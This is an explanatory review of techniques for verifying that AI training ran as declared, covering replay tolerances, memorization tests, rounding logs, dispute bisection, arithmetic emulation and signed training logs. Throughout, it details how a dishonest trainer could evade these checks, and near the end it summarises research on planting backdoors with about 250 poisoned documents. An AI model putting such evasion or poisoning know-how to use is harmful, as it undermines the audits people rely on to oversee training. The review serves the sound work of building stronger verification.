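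Even a single training step of a larger model would be difficult to check on one machine. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, the work that 16,384 GPUs did in one six-second step would take one H100 about 27 hours, or nearly six days with RepOps's slowdown. The GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory also could not hold the model's 4.9 terabytes of weights and optimizer averages. Auditors would need a cluster, and software that could imitate more complicated ways of dividing the work than Open-1B used. Open-1B's GPUs divided up the batch but not the individual matrix multiplications.

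Hatta concedes that requiring most developers to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible would be unrealistic at 2026 prices. The paper proposes starting with small, specialised models and letting outside organisations rebuild only parts of larger runs. Strict requirements could also favour rich companies, so Hatta would adjust the obligations to the size of the model. Where exact repetition is impractical, the trainer would have to specify how large a numerical difference is acceptable and which statistical test a verifier should use.

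## Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data: checks that allow for rounding noise

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced checks that accept a small difference between a replay and the record. One purpose was to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief who copies a model's final weights can claim to have trained it, but lacks the intermediate weights from the training run. The real trainer can give these to a verifier, who replays training from them. Jia and colleagues also intended the method for developers who spread training over computers they do not control.

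### What the trainer stores and the verifier replays

The trainer can train as usual but has to keep more records. It saves the weights every k steps, lists the examples in each batch, hashes the data and notes settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for particular batches.

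The verifier first runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look like random draws from a standard distribution. In experiments on two image networks, the larger network failed this test after one training step and the smaller one after about seven. If the trainer started from an existing model, it must supply a record for that model too.

For each pass through the data, the verifier then ranks the segments by how far the weights moved and replays the top Q. Honest updates tend to be small, so a jump between unrelated weights should rank near the top. Jia and colleagues concede that a trainer who knows this rule could plan to evade it, and suggest replaying some random segments as well.

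If a pass has S steps, the verifier repeats a fraction Qk/S of the run. The image networks took 390 steps per pass, so with a checkpoint every 39 steps and one replay per pass, the verifier would repeat a tenth of the training. Storing only one checkpoint per pass would save space, but the verifier would then have to repeat all of the training.

### How much difference to accept

After a replay, the verifier measures the distance between its own weights W′ and the recorded weights W, and accepts the segment if

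‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues place δ between two distances that the verifier can measure in advance. It must be larger than the greatest error in honest replays, and smaller than the distance between two models trained separately with different starting weights and batches.

On the smaller image network, the error after one replayed step was about 0.1% of the distance between separate models. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights and batches gave an error of about 95% of that distance, which left almost no room to set a tolerance between the two. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error to 57% but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Replaying one pass at a time gave an error below 57% without changing the training.

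The two limits can still be far apart, and the choice between them determines who suffers from mistakes. Suppose that honest replays end at an average distance of 0.10 from the record, measured as a share of how far the weights moved, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Replays of false segments average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and both follow a bell curve. The verifier replays 100 segments and rejects the trainer if any of them exceeds the tolerance. A dishonest trainer has falsified 2% of its segments. The results would be:

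| Tolerance | Honest trainers rejected | Dishonest trainers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 90% | 1.5% |
| 0.16 | 13% | 16% |
| 0.18 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.22 | almost none | 54% |

A verifier who chooses a wider tolerance can catch more of the false records by replaying more segments. At a tolerance of 0.18, 300 replays would reject about 1% of honest trainers and accept 1.5% of dishonest ones. At 0.14, the same number of replays would reject nearly every honest trainer. Alternatively, Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a failed segment several times to see whether the recorded weights lie clearly outside the spread of the replays.

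A verifier could also calculate the tolerance from the rules of floating-point arithmetic instead of measuring it. A calculated tolerance never rejects honest work, but it leaves more room for cheating. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mainly for running finished models. The team calculated the largest error that rounding could cause in each operation of a network, then measured the errors that occurred on four types of GPU. For language models and similar networks, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. When the team tried to alter a model's output without exceeding the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with none under the measured limits.

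The worked example assumes that false segments miss the record by random amounts, but a forger could deliberately keep those amounts small. Researchers later showed that records of training that never took place could pass Proof-of-Learning. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this weakness to the errors that the check has to allow for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making Proof-of-Learning robust to such forgery as an unsolved problem, and cites the view that a full solution depends on a better understanding of how training works.

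### Proof-of-Training-Data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Training-Data, a method meant to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. This is a harder task than Proof-of-Learning's, because a developer hiding harmful data may be willing to do more computing than honest training would take, while Proof-of-Learning only has to stop people who want to do less.

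The trainer hands over a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. It also has to let the data determine the random choices in the run. If d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data, H is a hash function and r is a 32-bit number of the trainer's choice, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

A public random number generator turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would change the seed and therefore the whole order. A trainer therefore cannot finish a run and then look for another dataset, or convenient starting weights, that would explain the final weights. The number r lets a trainer run several experiments on the same data, so the trainer can still choose which run to release.

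### Testing what the model remembers

Replay is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that they could apply to all of them. They found that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they measure the advantage as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

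Held-out text comes from the same dataset but is not used in training. If the transcript is true, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment containing d. The jump should be missing if the trainer invented a checkpoint or trained on other data.

The same idea gives an upper limit on how much declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose during the segment for a sample of declared texts and for held-out texts. It then finds the level below which the lowest 10% of held-out texts fall. About 10% of skipped texts should also fall below this level, but texts that the model trained on rarely should. If 4% of the declared texts fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. If 0.2% do, the limit is about 2%. A high limit does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, so the verifier would replay the segment to find out.

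Most of the experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On GPT-2, they removed 5%, 50% or 95% of the data from a segment. Using a 1% sample of the text, the test could consistently distinguish even the 5% removal from honest training. In another trial, the transcript switched from one run to another halfway through. The later checkpoints showed no memorization of the text from before the switch, and the weights jumped at that point.

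The memory tests add about 1.3% to the run's computation. The verifier computes roughly four losses for each text in a 1% sample, and each takes about a third of the work of a training update. The figure excludes replays of suspicious segments.

Undeclared additions are much harder to catch. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one segment, the memory test did not detect it, because the verifier cannot test the model on texts it does not know about. But the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, as they also did when the extra data was only 5% but consisted of code. A verifier could notice this and replay the segment. Both tests would miss a modest addition to a few segments, though, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning,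 where the trainer does not know the data in advance and so cannot derive the seed from it.

The method also depends on models continuing to remember recent text in this way, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that they may not always do so. Near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, the effect was weak in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model.

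Later evidence from larger models is encouraging. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models assign higher probabilities to texts from later in training, using more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probabilities matched the order of the original training data so closely that chance would produce such a match at most about once in 100 million times. If the trainer shuffled the data at random, the test gives the exact odds of a false match. It can link a model to the run it came from, but it does not reveal what else the model was trained on. As Liu and Sharma note, evidence from what a model has memorized can usually show only that a trainer used a text, not that the trainer left one out.

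### SciCheck and the limits of statistics

A log of losses and gradient sizes is far smaller than a set of checkpoints, so a verifier might hope to recognise a false run from the log alone. *SciCheck* (November 2026) tests this idea with two layers of checks. In the first layer, the verifier trains a reference model with the declared settings and records 15 or 16 statistics at every step, such as the loss and gradient size. A program called the judge learns what these statistics normally look like and compares them with the trainer's submitted log. In the second layer, called the spot-check, the verifier replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

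The experiments covered 2,700 training runs on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One network classified data from particle physics, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed pictures of handwritten digits. Some of the dishonest trainers tampered with the gradients, some corrupted the training data, and some skipped part of the computation.

The F1 score combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. It was 0.966 for the physics network, 0.906 for the cat-and-dog network and 0.976 for the digit network. A perfect score is 1, and a verifier who rejected every run would have scored 0.40. The checks rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the cat-and-dog network and no honest runs of the other two.

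Most of this accuracy came from the spot-check, which on its own did as well as both layers together on two networks and slightly better on the third. The statistics worked best against tampering that affected every step. For example, if a trainer reverses the sign of a fraction s of the numbers in each gradient, one measure of how consistently the gradient points in a single direction falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value. Reversing 30% of the signs reduces this measure to 16% of normal, which is easy to see.

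Given one fabricated log and one real one, the three statistical detectors rated the fabricated log as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The trainer supplies the numbers, so a log can look normal even if nobody did the computation behind it. A verifier can use such statistics to find accidents and crude tampering, but needs checkpoints and replay to establish that the training took place.

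The spot-check missed fabrication about as often as random sampling would predict. When a tenth of the run was missing, 31% to 47% of the dishonest runs passed. When 30% was missing, 2% to 4% passed, and when half was missing, none did. In almost every missed case that the researchers traced for the cat-and-dog network, all ten replayed segments were genuine.

The one exception shows the cost of a wide tolerance. If w is the recorded start of a segment, w′ its recorded end and ŵ the end of the replay, the error is

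e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖.

An exact replay has an error of 0, and a record in which the weights never changed has an error of 1. Each verifier set its tolerance at ten times the largest error it found when replaying its own honest run. Because some of the GPU operations in the cat-and-dog network were not repeatable, these tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One verifier with a tolerance of 0.65 replayed a segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The error was 0.58, so the segment passed, but it would have failed at a tolerance of 0.5. Even with these wide tolerances, the spot-check wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of the same network.

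The method also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the verifier has to train the reference model. Each spot-check after that takes less than 1.5 seconds, so the extra computing would be easier to justify if many runs shared the same settings. The protocol does not yet require the segments to join up into one run that ends at the submitted model, and the experiments did not test forged records designed to pass a replay.

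### OVIG and the comparison of gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune an existing model. The provider commits to a chain of checkpoints that starts at the declared model and ends at the one it returns. A committee then replays a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints.

To judge the replay, the committee computes a gradient at each of the two sets of weights, using the same batch of data, and compares the gradients number by number instead of measuring the distance between the weights. Su and colleagues give two reasons for this. Limits on the size of updates can make a deviation look smaller in the weights than it was in the gradient. A single distance can also hide a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny differences. Their method sets a separate limit for each of many percentiles, so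 the typical differences and the largest ones must both fall within normal bounds.

To find these limits, they replayed honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For most tests, they then tripled the limits to add a margin. The four models they used included Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. Even without the margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. When they reused limits from one setup in another, with the margin, the highest rejection rate was 1.1%, which occurred when limits measured on mathematics problems were applied to a dataset of general instructions.

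These rates apply to single intervals. In one configuration that Su and colleagues recommend, the committee replays 25 intervals and rejects the provider if any of them fails. If each honest interval independently failed 1.1% of the time, about 24% of honest providers would fail the audit. A client who changes the data would therefore be wise to measure the limits again.

The system caught every simple deviation in the intervals it checked, such as leaving out a tenth of a batch or secretly using less precise arithmetic. These deviations typically produced differences hundreds to millions of times larger than the limits. Su and colleagues then tested a provider who knows the limits and makes the largest change they allow, aiming to alter 100 chosen predictions. They picked predictions that were already close to changing, which made the test more demanding. In Qwen3-4B, the provider altered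 86% of these predictions with no check in place and none with the limits on gradients.

They also ran this test with a limit on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning. The table shows the percentage of chosen predictions that the provider could alter without exceeding that limit:

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (language) | Qwen3-4B (language) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
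| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

A longer interval needs a wider tolerance, which lets the provider hide a larger change. With limits on gradients, the figure stayed at zero for all three models and every interval length. A memory test modelled on Proof-of-Training-Data did not hinder the provider on Qwen3-4B, where 86% of the predictions still changed. That comparison left out the replays that Choi and colleagues use alongside the memory test, but it confirms that small, targeted changes need not affect how well a model remembers its declared data.

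Long intervals between checkpoints save a lot of storage. For a million-step run that adjusted 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, saving every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 gibibytes. With a committee of five replaying 5% of the intervals, the audit added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues don't need a tolerance because they log how the trainer's hardware rounded, but Su and colleagues estimate that this would take over 1,000 times as much storage in the same setting.

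The limits on gradients come from experiments, so they offer no guarantee against untested kinds of manipulation. The method also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored averages. And since the committee replays only 5% of the intervals, a single false interval has a 95% chance of escaping. To address this, Su and colleagues require the provider to pay a deposit and lose some or all of it if any replay fails. The deposit has to be larger when the committee checks less. In their example, it is about $490 if the committee replays 5% of the intervals and $2,440 if it replays 1%. To set the amount, the client has to estimate what the provider could gain by cheating, which is easy for the computing time saved by skipping steps but harder for a hidden backdoor.

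## Recording how the hardware rounded, so that another machine can follow

Allowing a tolerance gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat, and fixing the order of arithmetic slows the training. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a third approach, in which the trainer uses its own hardware as usual and logs which way it rounded certain numbers. An auditor with a different type of GPU follows the log and gets identical weights, so the two can compare hashes.

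### What goes into the log

Rounding differences between GPUs start in the last digits of a number. The trainer therefore computes each layer of the network in a more precise format than the model needs, such as 64-bit instead of 32-bit, and then rounds the layer's outputs to the shorter format. It does the same with the gradients in the backward pass. Usually both machines round to the same 32-bit number, which erases the difference. They round to different numbers when their results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers.

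Suppose, for simplicity, that the shorter format holds only whole numbers. The trainer computes 7.4998 and rounds it down to 7. The auditor computes 7.5003, which would round up to 8. If the trainer has logged "down", the auditor can copy that choice and also get 7.

Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer computes 7.0002 and the auditor computes 6.9999. Ordinary rounding gives both of them 7, but the trainer rounded down to get there, and an auditor who copied that direction would get 6. The trainer therefore sets a threshold, say 0.4, and logs a direction only when its result is further than that from the rounded value. The result 7.4998 is 0.4998 away from 7, so the trainer logs "down". The result 7.0002 is only 0.0002 away, so the trainer logs "ignore" and the auditor rounds normally.

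A higher threshold produces more "ignore" entries, and long runs of identical entries compress well. But if the threshold is too high, the trainer will log "ignore" for a result that the auditor rounds the other way. Srivastava and colleagues choose a threshold for each kind of layer. They run the layer on different types of GPU with the same random inputs, collect the cases where the GPUs round differently, and search for the highest threshold at which none of those cases would be logged as "ignore".

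On a scale where the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers is 1 and the midpoint is 0.5, the threshold was 0.305 for a convolution (the main operation in image networks), 0.465 for an ordinary linear layer and 0.499 for layers that rescale their inputs. If results fall evenly across the gap, the trainer logs a direction for about 39%, 7% and 0.2% of the outputs respectively.

These thresholds come from experiments, so a larger difference in a real run could still make two honest machines diverge. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper presenting a system for settling disputes over outsourced training, objects that nothing guarantees the differences will stay small enough.

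### Tests on three types of GPU

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, and the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly in every pairing. The weights diverged when the auditor rounded without following the log.

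| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Roundings the auditor had to change | 25 | 21 |

The auditor needed fewer than one in four million of the log entries. When both parties rounded more coarsely, dropping the last five bits of each 32-bit number, the auditor needed none. Accuracy did not fall, but training took longer. The trainer can't safely omit the log, because it doesn't know in advance which entries an auditor will need.

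The GPT-2 log takes about 140 times less storage than saving the weights at every step, but a Proof-of-Learning trainer who saved the weights only every 140 steps would need about the same amount. The whole ResNet-50 run would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs. GPT-2 processed 512 tokens per step, so its log takes about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for the 400 billion tokens used for Open-1B would take about 16 petabytes, and a model with more or wider layers would need more storage per token.

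Arun and colleagues also criticise the size of the logs, but they attribute the GPT-2 figures to the version with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used a model less than a tenth that size, so the problem is worse than they suggest. They add that the trainer has to compute in a more precise format than the finished model uses, which loses much of the speed and memory savings of 16-bit arithmetic.

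Srivastava and colleagues left training on several GPUs for future work. Larger projects have since used other methods. For example, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of operations for Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, instead of logging how each chip rounded.

### What a dishonest trainer could do with the log

If the auditor's hashes match, the weights follow from the declared data, the declared code and the logged roundings. An undeclared dataset would still cause a mismatch. But the auditor has to take the roundings from the trainer, which could choose them to its own advantage.

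Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use. The trainer finds n results that the two machines would round differently, tries both directions for each, and picks its favorite of the 2^n resulting models. They argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because every candidate uses the declared data and settings. They add that few results need correcting and that the models differ only slightly. In their comparison, changing the GPU moved the weights by 1.1 units on average, compared with 133 for changing the order of the data.

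The trainer has more freedom to alter results than this argument implies. At 21 results per step, n would reach about 45,000 over the GPT-2 run. The paper's correction rule also does not require the auditor's result to be near a midpoint. If the auditor computes 7.9 and the log entry is "down", the auditor rounds to 7. A trainer could use such entries to shift almost any output slightly.

The auditor could stop most of this by applying the threshold to its own results. It would refuse to round 7.9 down, because 7.9 is only 0.1 from 8. It could also count its corrections, since an honest trainer's log needed only 20 to 25 per step in these tests. A careful trainer could still choose which way to round about two dozen results at each step.

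Each choice would change a number by about one part in ten million. But Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by a single bit at the start of training produced a network that gave different answers. A trainer could therefore try many sets of roundings and keep the model it preferred, much as it could with random seeds. Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether the trainer could steer training more precisely.

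### Settling a dispute by halving

When an auditor's hashes do not match, someone has to decide whether the trainer or the auditor made the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a procedure that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. It needs a judge, who may have very little computing power:

1. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree and hands over the root.
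2. The auditor repeats the whole run, following the rounding log, and builds its own tree.
3. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If these differ, the first discrepancy is in that half. Otherwise it is in the second half.
4. They keep halving until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, where the first matches and the second does not.
5. The judge repeats only the training between those two checkpoints.

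For a run with 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 rounds. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The auditor is accountable too, because it has to identify the exact interval where it says the trainer went wrong.

Halving saves work for the judge, but the auditor still has to re-run the whole training, which took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training in the tests. Choi and colleagues had rejected full re-runs as too expensive for governments. But the audit exposes a single false step anywhere in the run, and one honest auditor is enough. The search works only if the parties' arithmetic matches exactly, because ordinary rounding noise would make even honest parties disagree from the first checkpoint, and the search would always end there.

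Verde narrows a dispute between providers to a single operation. The client gives the same job to at least two providers and needs a referee only if their results differ. Every round, each provider sends a list of perhaps 20 or 100 hashes. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers repeat the segment of training that ends there, with more frequent checkpoints, until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 hashes per round, each provider repeats less than 6% of the run. With 100, it repeats about 1%, but storing that many copies of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights takes a few terabytes.

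A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. For each operation, the providers hash a description of the operation, its inputs and its outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and looks at the cause:

- If the providers describe different operations, the referee checks the client's specification.
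- If their inputs differ, the referee checks them against the starting checkpoint or the earlier operation that produced them, on which the providers agree.
- If only their outputs differ, the referee recomputes that operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The providers and the referee must all get the same bits from the same operation, or an honest provider could lose. Verde used an early version of RepOps to ensure this, but that version worked only in 32-bit arithmetic with one GPU per provider. The method also needs at least one honest provider, because no dispute arises if all of them collude on the same false result.

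Yao and colleagues apply a similar search to finished models without requiring exact arithmetic. The challenger ignores differences within limits measured for each operation. Finding the disputed operation took about 11 rounds when they split the model in two each time, and about 3 when they split it into 12 or more parts. But if the difference is too small to violate the theoretical limits on rounding error, a committee votes on it, so the client must trust most of the committee's members.

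### Working out the order of addition

An auditor who can predict how the trainer's chips will round does not need a rounding log. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped develop the rounding log, worked out the rules that NVIDIA's matrix units follow. They fed the chips numbers chosen so that each possible order of addition would give a different result. In 16-bit arithmetic, chips of the A100's generation add eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while those of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once. A program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor matched the chips in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

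Larger multiplications consist of many small ones, and NVIDIA's closed library, cuBLAS, decides how to combine them. Yang and colleagues reconstructed these decisions with a test that uses 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number r. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1,024 + r rounds to 1,024. The result is therefore 0 if the library adds r to 1,024 before subtracting 1,024, but r survives if the two large numbers cancel in a separate group. The researchers put r first in a sum of 576 products and moved the large pair to later and later positions. The result stayed at 0 until the whole pair had passed the first 192 positions, which showed that the library adds those 192 products as a group.

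Yang and colleagues wrote an open program that follows the reconstructed orders. On NVIDIA's GB300, it matched cuBLAS bit for bit for 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. The other 60 differed because of a fault in cuBLAS, which leaves out the last few products at certain sizes. When every number in the matrices is 1, a sum of 8,648 products should be 8,648, but cuBLAS returned 8,640. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication does not use the faulty routine. If an honest trainer's software did use it, an auditor who computed the sum correctly might accuse the trainer of cheating.

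For large multiplications, the open program ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, so an auditor could use it on a GPU. Yang and colleagues did not test it in a complete training job, and they describe the order of addition in attention only in theory.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends this kind of reconstruction to a whole language model. Apart from the few kernels with atomic additions, ordinary inference software returned the same bits whenever the chip type, weights, division of work among GPUs, software versions and batch size stayed the same. Usually only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the operator has to log just one extra number each time the model processes a batch.

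Using this information, Cankaya's emulator reproduced a complete forward pass of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on an ordinary processor, matching an A100 bit for bit. It did not match the H100 on some short texts. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the results of one matrix multiplication differed, because cuBLAS had switched to a kernel whose order of addition Cankaya did not know. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction also covers the H100 and might supply that order.

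A verifier with suitable chips may not need an emulator. The H100 and the newer H200 produced identical results, although the A100 and the A40, which belong to the same generation, did not. With an exact replay, a verifier could also often detect a false batch size, unless the true and false sizes happened to produce the same bits. When Cankaya instead replayed work from an A100 on an H100 without emulation, a false batch size changed the results no more than the change of chip did. Cankaya suggests that operators could be required to avoid batch-invariant kernels like DeepSeek's, so that undeclared work in a batch would change the results.

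It is uncertain how much computation emulation requires. Cankaya considers a check of 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each, which has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the check would occupy about three server processors for a day without emulation, and at least ten times as many with it.

Even the tenfold figure looks optimistic, since it requires each processor to perform about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Badash and colleagues took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, which is fewer than 3 billion operations a second. Their program was not optimised, and their processor was much smaller than those in the estimate. At that speed, the matrix multiplications in a training step the size of Open-1B's would take about six months.

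Cankaya's emulator also covers only finished models. During training, the backward pass can contain atomic additions, so even a complete list of settings does not determine the result. For emulation to work, the trainer would have to use deterministic kernels, and the verifier would have to reconstruct those too. In principle, a rounding log could handle atomic additions, because it records how the trainer's results were rounded, so the verifier does not have to predict them.

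## Training Witnesses: a signed log written during training and checked at random

If training updates are repeated on the trainer's own machines, straight after they first run, an auditor does not need to imitate the trainer's hardware. In Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026), a program running beside the training code writes a signed log entry for every update and repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. The verifier checks the log without repeating any training.

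Liu and Sharma designed the system for researchers who compare training methods. A reviewer who doubts a claim about pretraining can seldom afford to repeat the run, so Liu and Sharma ask the trainer to produce the evidence. They also built a public leaderboard website that checks each log as it arrives.

### What each entry fixes

The log opens with a number issued only for that run and hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer's starting state and the update rule. The update rule is the compiled program that carries out one training step. The system measures this program's size because a trainer could otherwise hide training text in it and keep that text out of the data record.

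For each update, the logging program then does the following:

1. Before the update, it records a compressed fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, and hashes of the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new hash of the optimizer's state.
3. It hashes these records together with the previous entry and uses the result to draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it selects the update for replay.
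4. For a selected update, it restores the earlier state and runs the update rule again. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.

The random number depends on the recorded results, so the trainer has to commit to an update before learning whether the program will check it.

Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would break the rest of the chain. The program signs each entry with a new key, which it derives by hashing the previous key. Someone who stole the key for step 50,000 could forge later entries but could not recover the earlier keys. The state at the end of each entry must also match the state at the start of the next. To check a released model, the verifier computes the sketch of its weights and looks for it in the log.

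The replay uses the same chips and the same compiled program, so the training only has to be deterministic, not bitwise reproducible. Atomic additions could still make an honest update fail. Liu and Sharma's proof that honest logs always pass assumes a deterministic update.

### The sketch of the weights

Hashing all of Open-1B's state added about 6 seconds to each step. Liu and Sharma make the fingerprint of the weights cheaper by shrinking them first. They multiply each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns:

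r = θQ.

If a row of θ has 1,000 weights and Q has 10 columns, the row shrinks to 10 numbers. The program then hashes these numbers.

A change δ to that row leaves the sketch the same only if δQ = 0, which amounts to 10 equations. Because Q is random, no change to 10 or fewer weights can satisfy all of them, but a carefully chosen change to 11 can. Each replay checks a randomly chosen weight to catch such changes, but this works well only if they affect much of the model. If a trainer altered 11 weights out of 100 million, the chance of picking one of them would be about one in nine million.

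The proof therefore gives little protection against a change designed to escape the sketch, but Liu and Sharma tested such changes in an experiment. They tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's predictions on some chosen texts while preserving its predictions on others, altering the model only in directions that the sketch does not measure. The sketch still detected every altered model that they plotted, apparently because small numerical traces remained. They tested only one small model and short texts of 64 tokens, so a more determined attacker might do better.

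### Asking whether a document was used

The log also contains a hash of every short window of text in each batch. In Liu and Sharma's sample code, a window is 32 tokens long. If the tokens in a window are the numbers t₁ to t_L, its hash is

h = t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. When the window moves along by one token, the program can update h with a few operations instead of starting again.

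Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a model trained on a 100-token benchmark question. The question contains 69 windows of 32 tokens, and the verifier searches the log for their hashes. If all 69 hashes appear in order in one batch, the trainer used the question. If none appears, no logged update used an exact copy of any 32-token stretch of the question, though an update missing from the log could have.

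The search finds only exact copies. Changing one token in every 32 would change all the hashes, so the search would miss a translated or reworded benchmark question. The trainer can keep the text private, although anyone who already has a document can test whether it was used. The leaderboard compares the hashes with a central collection of known texts and displays the share of the training data that matches.

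### Cost and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their reference run, which trained a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs, logging and checking 1% of updates increased the time per step by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Most of the delay came from copying the optimizer's state out of GPU memory, in case the program selected the update for replay, and from waiting for the log to catch up. Open-1B's exact arithmetic and hashing made training 6.7 times slower, but they let outsiders repeat any step on their own machines.

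Checking the log takes little computation. The verifier's program reads it once, on a single processor core, without holding all of it in memory.

To measure detection, Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed training text without declaring it. With 1% of updates checked, the system caught nearly every alteration at least as large as those in earlier research on poisoning attacks, and detection rates closely matched the theory. The system clearly improves on Proof-of-Training-Data at detecting added text, since that method's memory test missed even a 50% addition. Replaying an update with only the declared batch produces weights that differ from the trainer's, whether or not the verifier can guess what was added.

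### A change confined to a few updates

In those tests, however, Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run. If the program checks each update with a probability of 1%, and a check always exposes a false update, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is

1 − 0.99^k.

| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 250 | 92% |
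| 460 | 99% |

The protection therefore depends on how few updates a trainer needs to change the model in a harmful way.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models did not need more poison than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of training tokens.

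If a trainer secretly scattered 250 such documents over a long run, nearly every one would fall in a different update, and checking a random 1% of updates would catch the trainer about 92% of the time. The trainer could lower that chance by putting the documents in fewer updates. All 250 would fit in one batch, since they total about 420,000 tokens, less than a tenth of an Open-1B batch. But using a single batch might not work, because Souly and colleagues found that denser poisoning required more examples. They suspect that a model needs several successive updates to learn the behavior.

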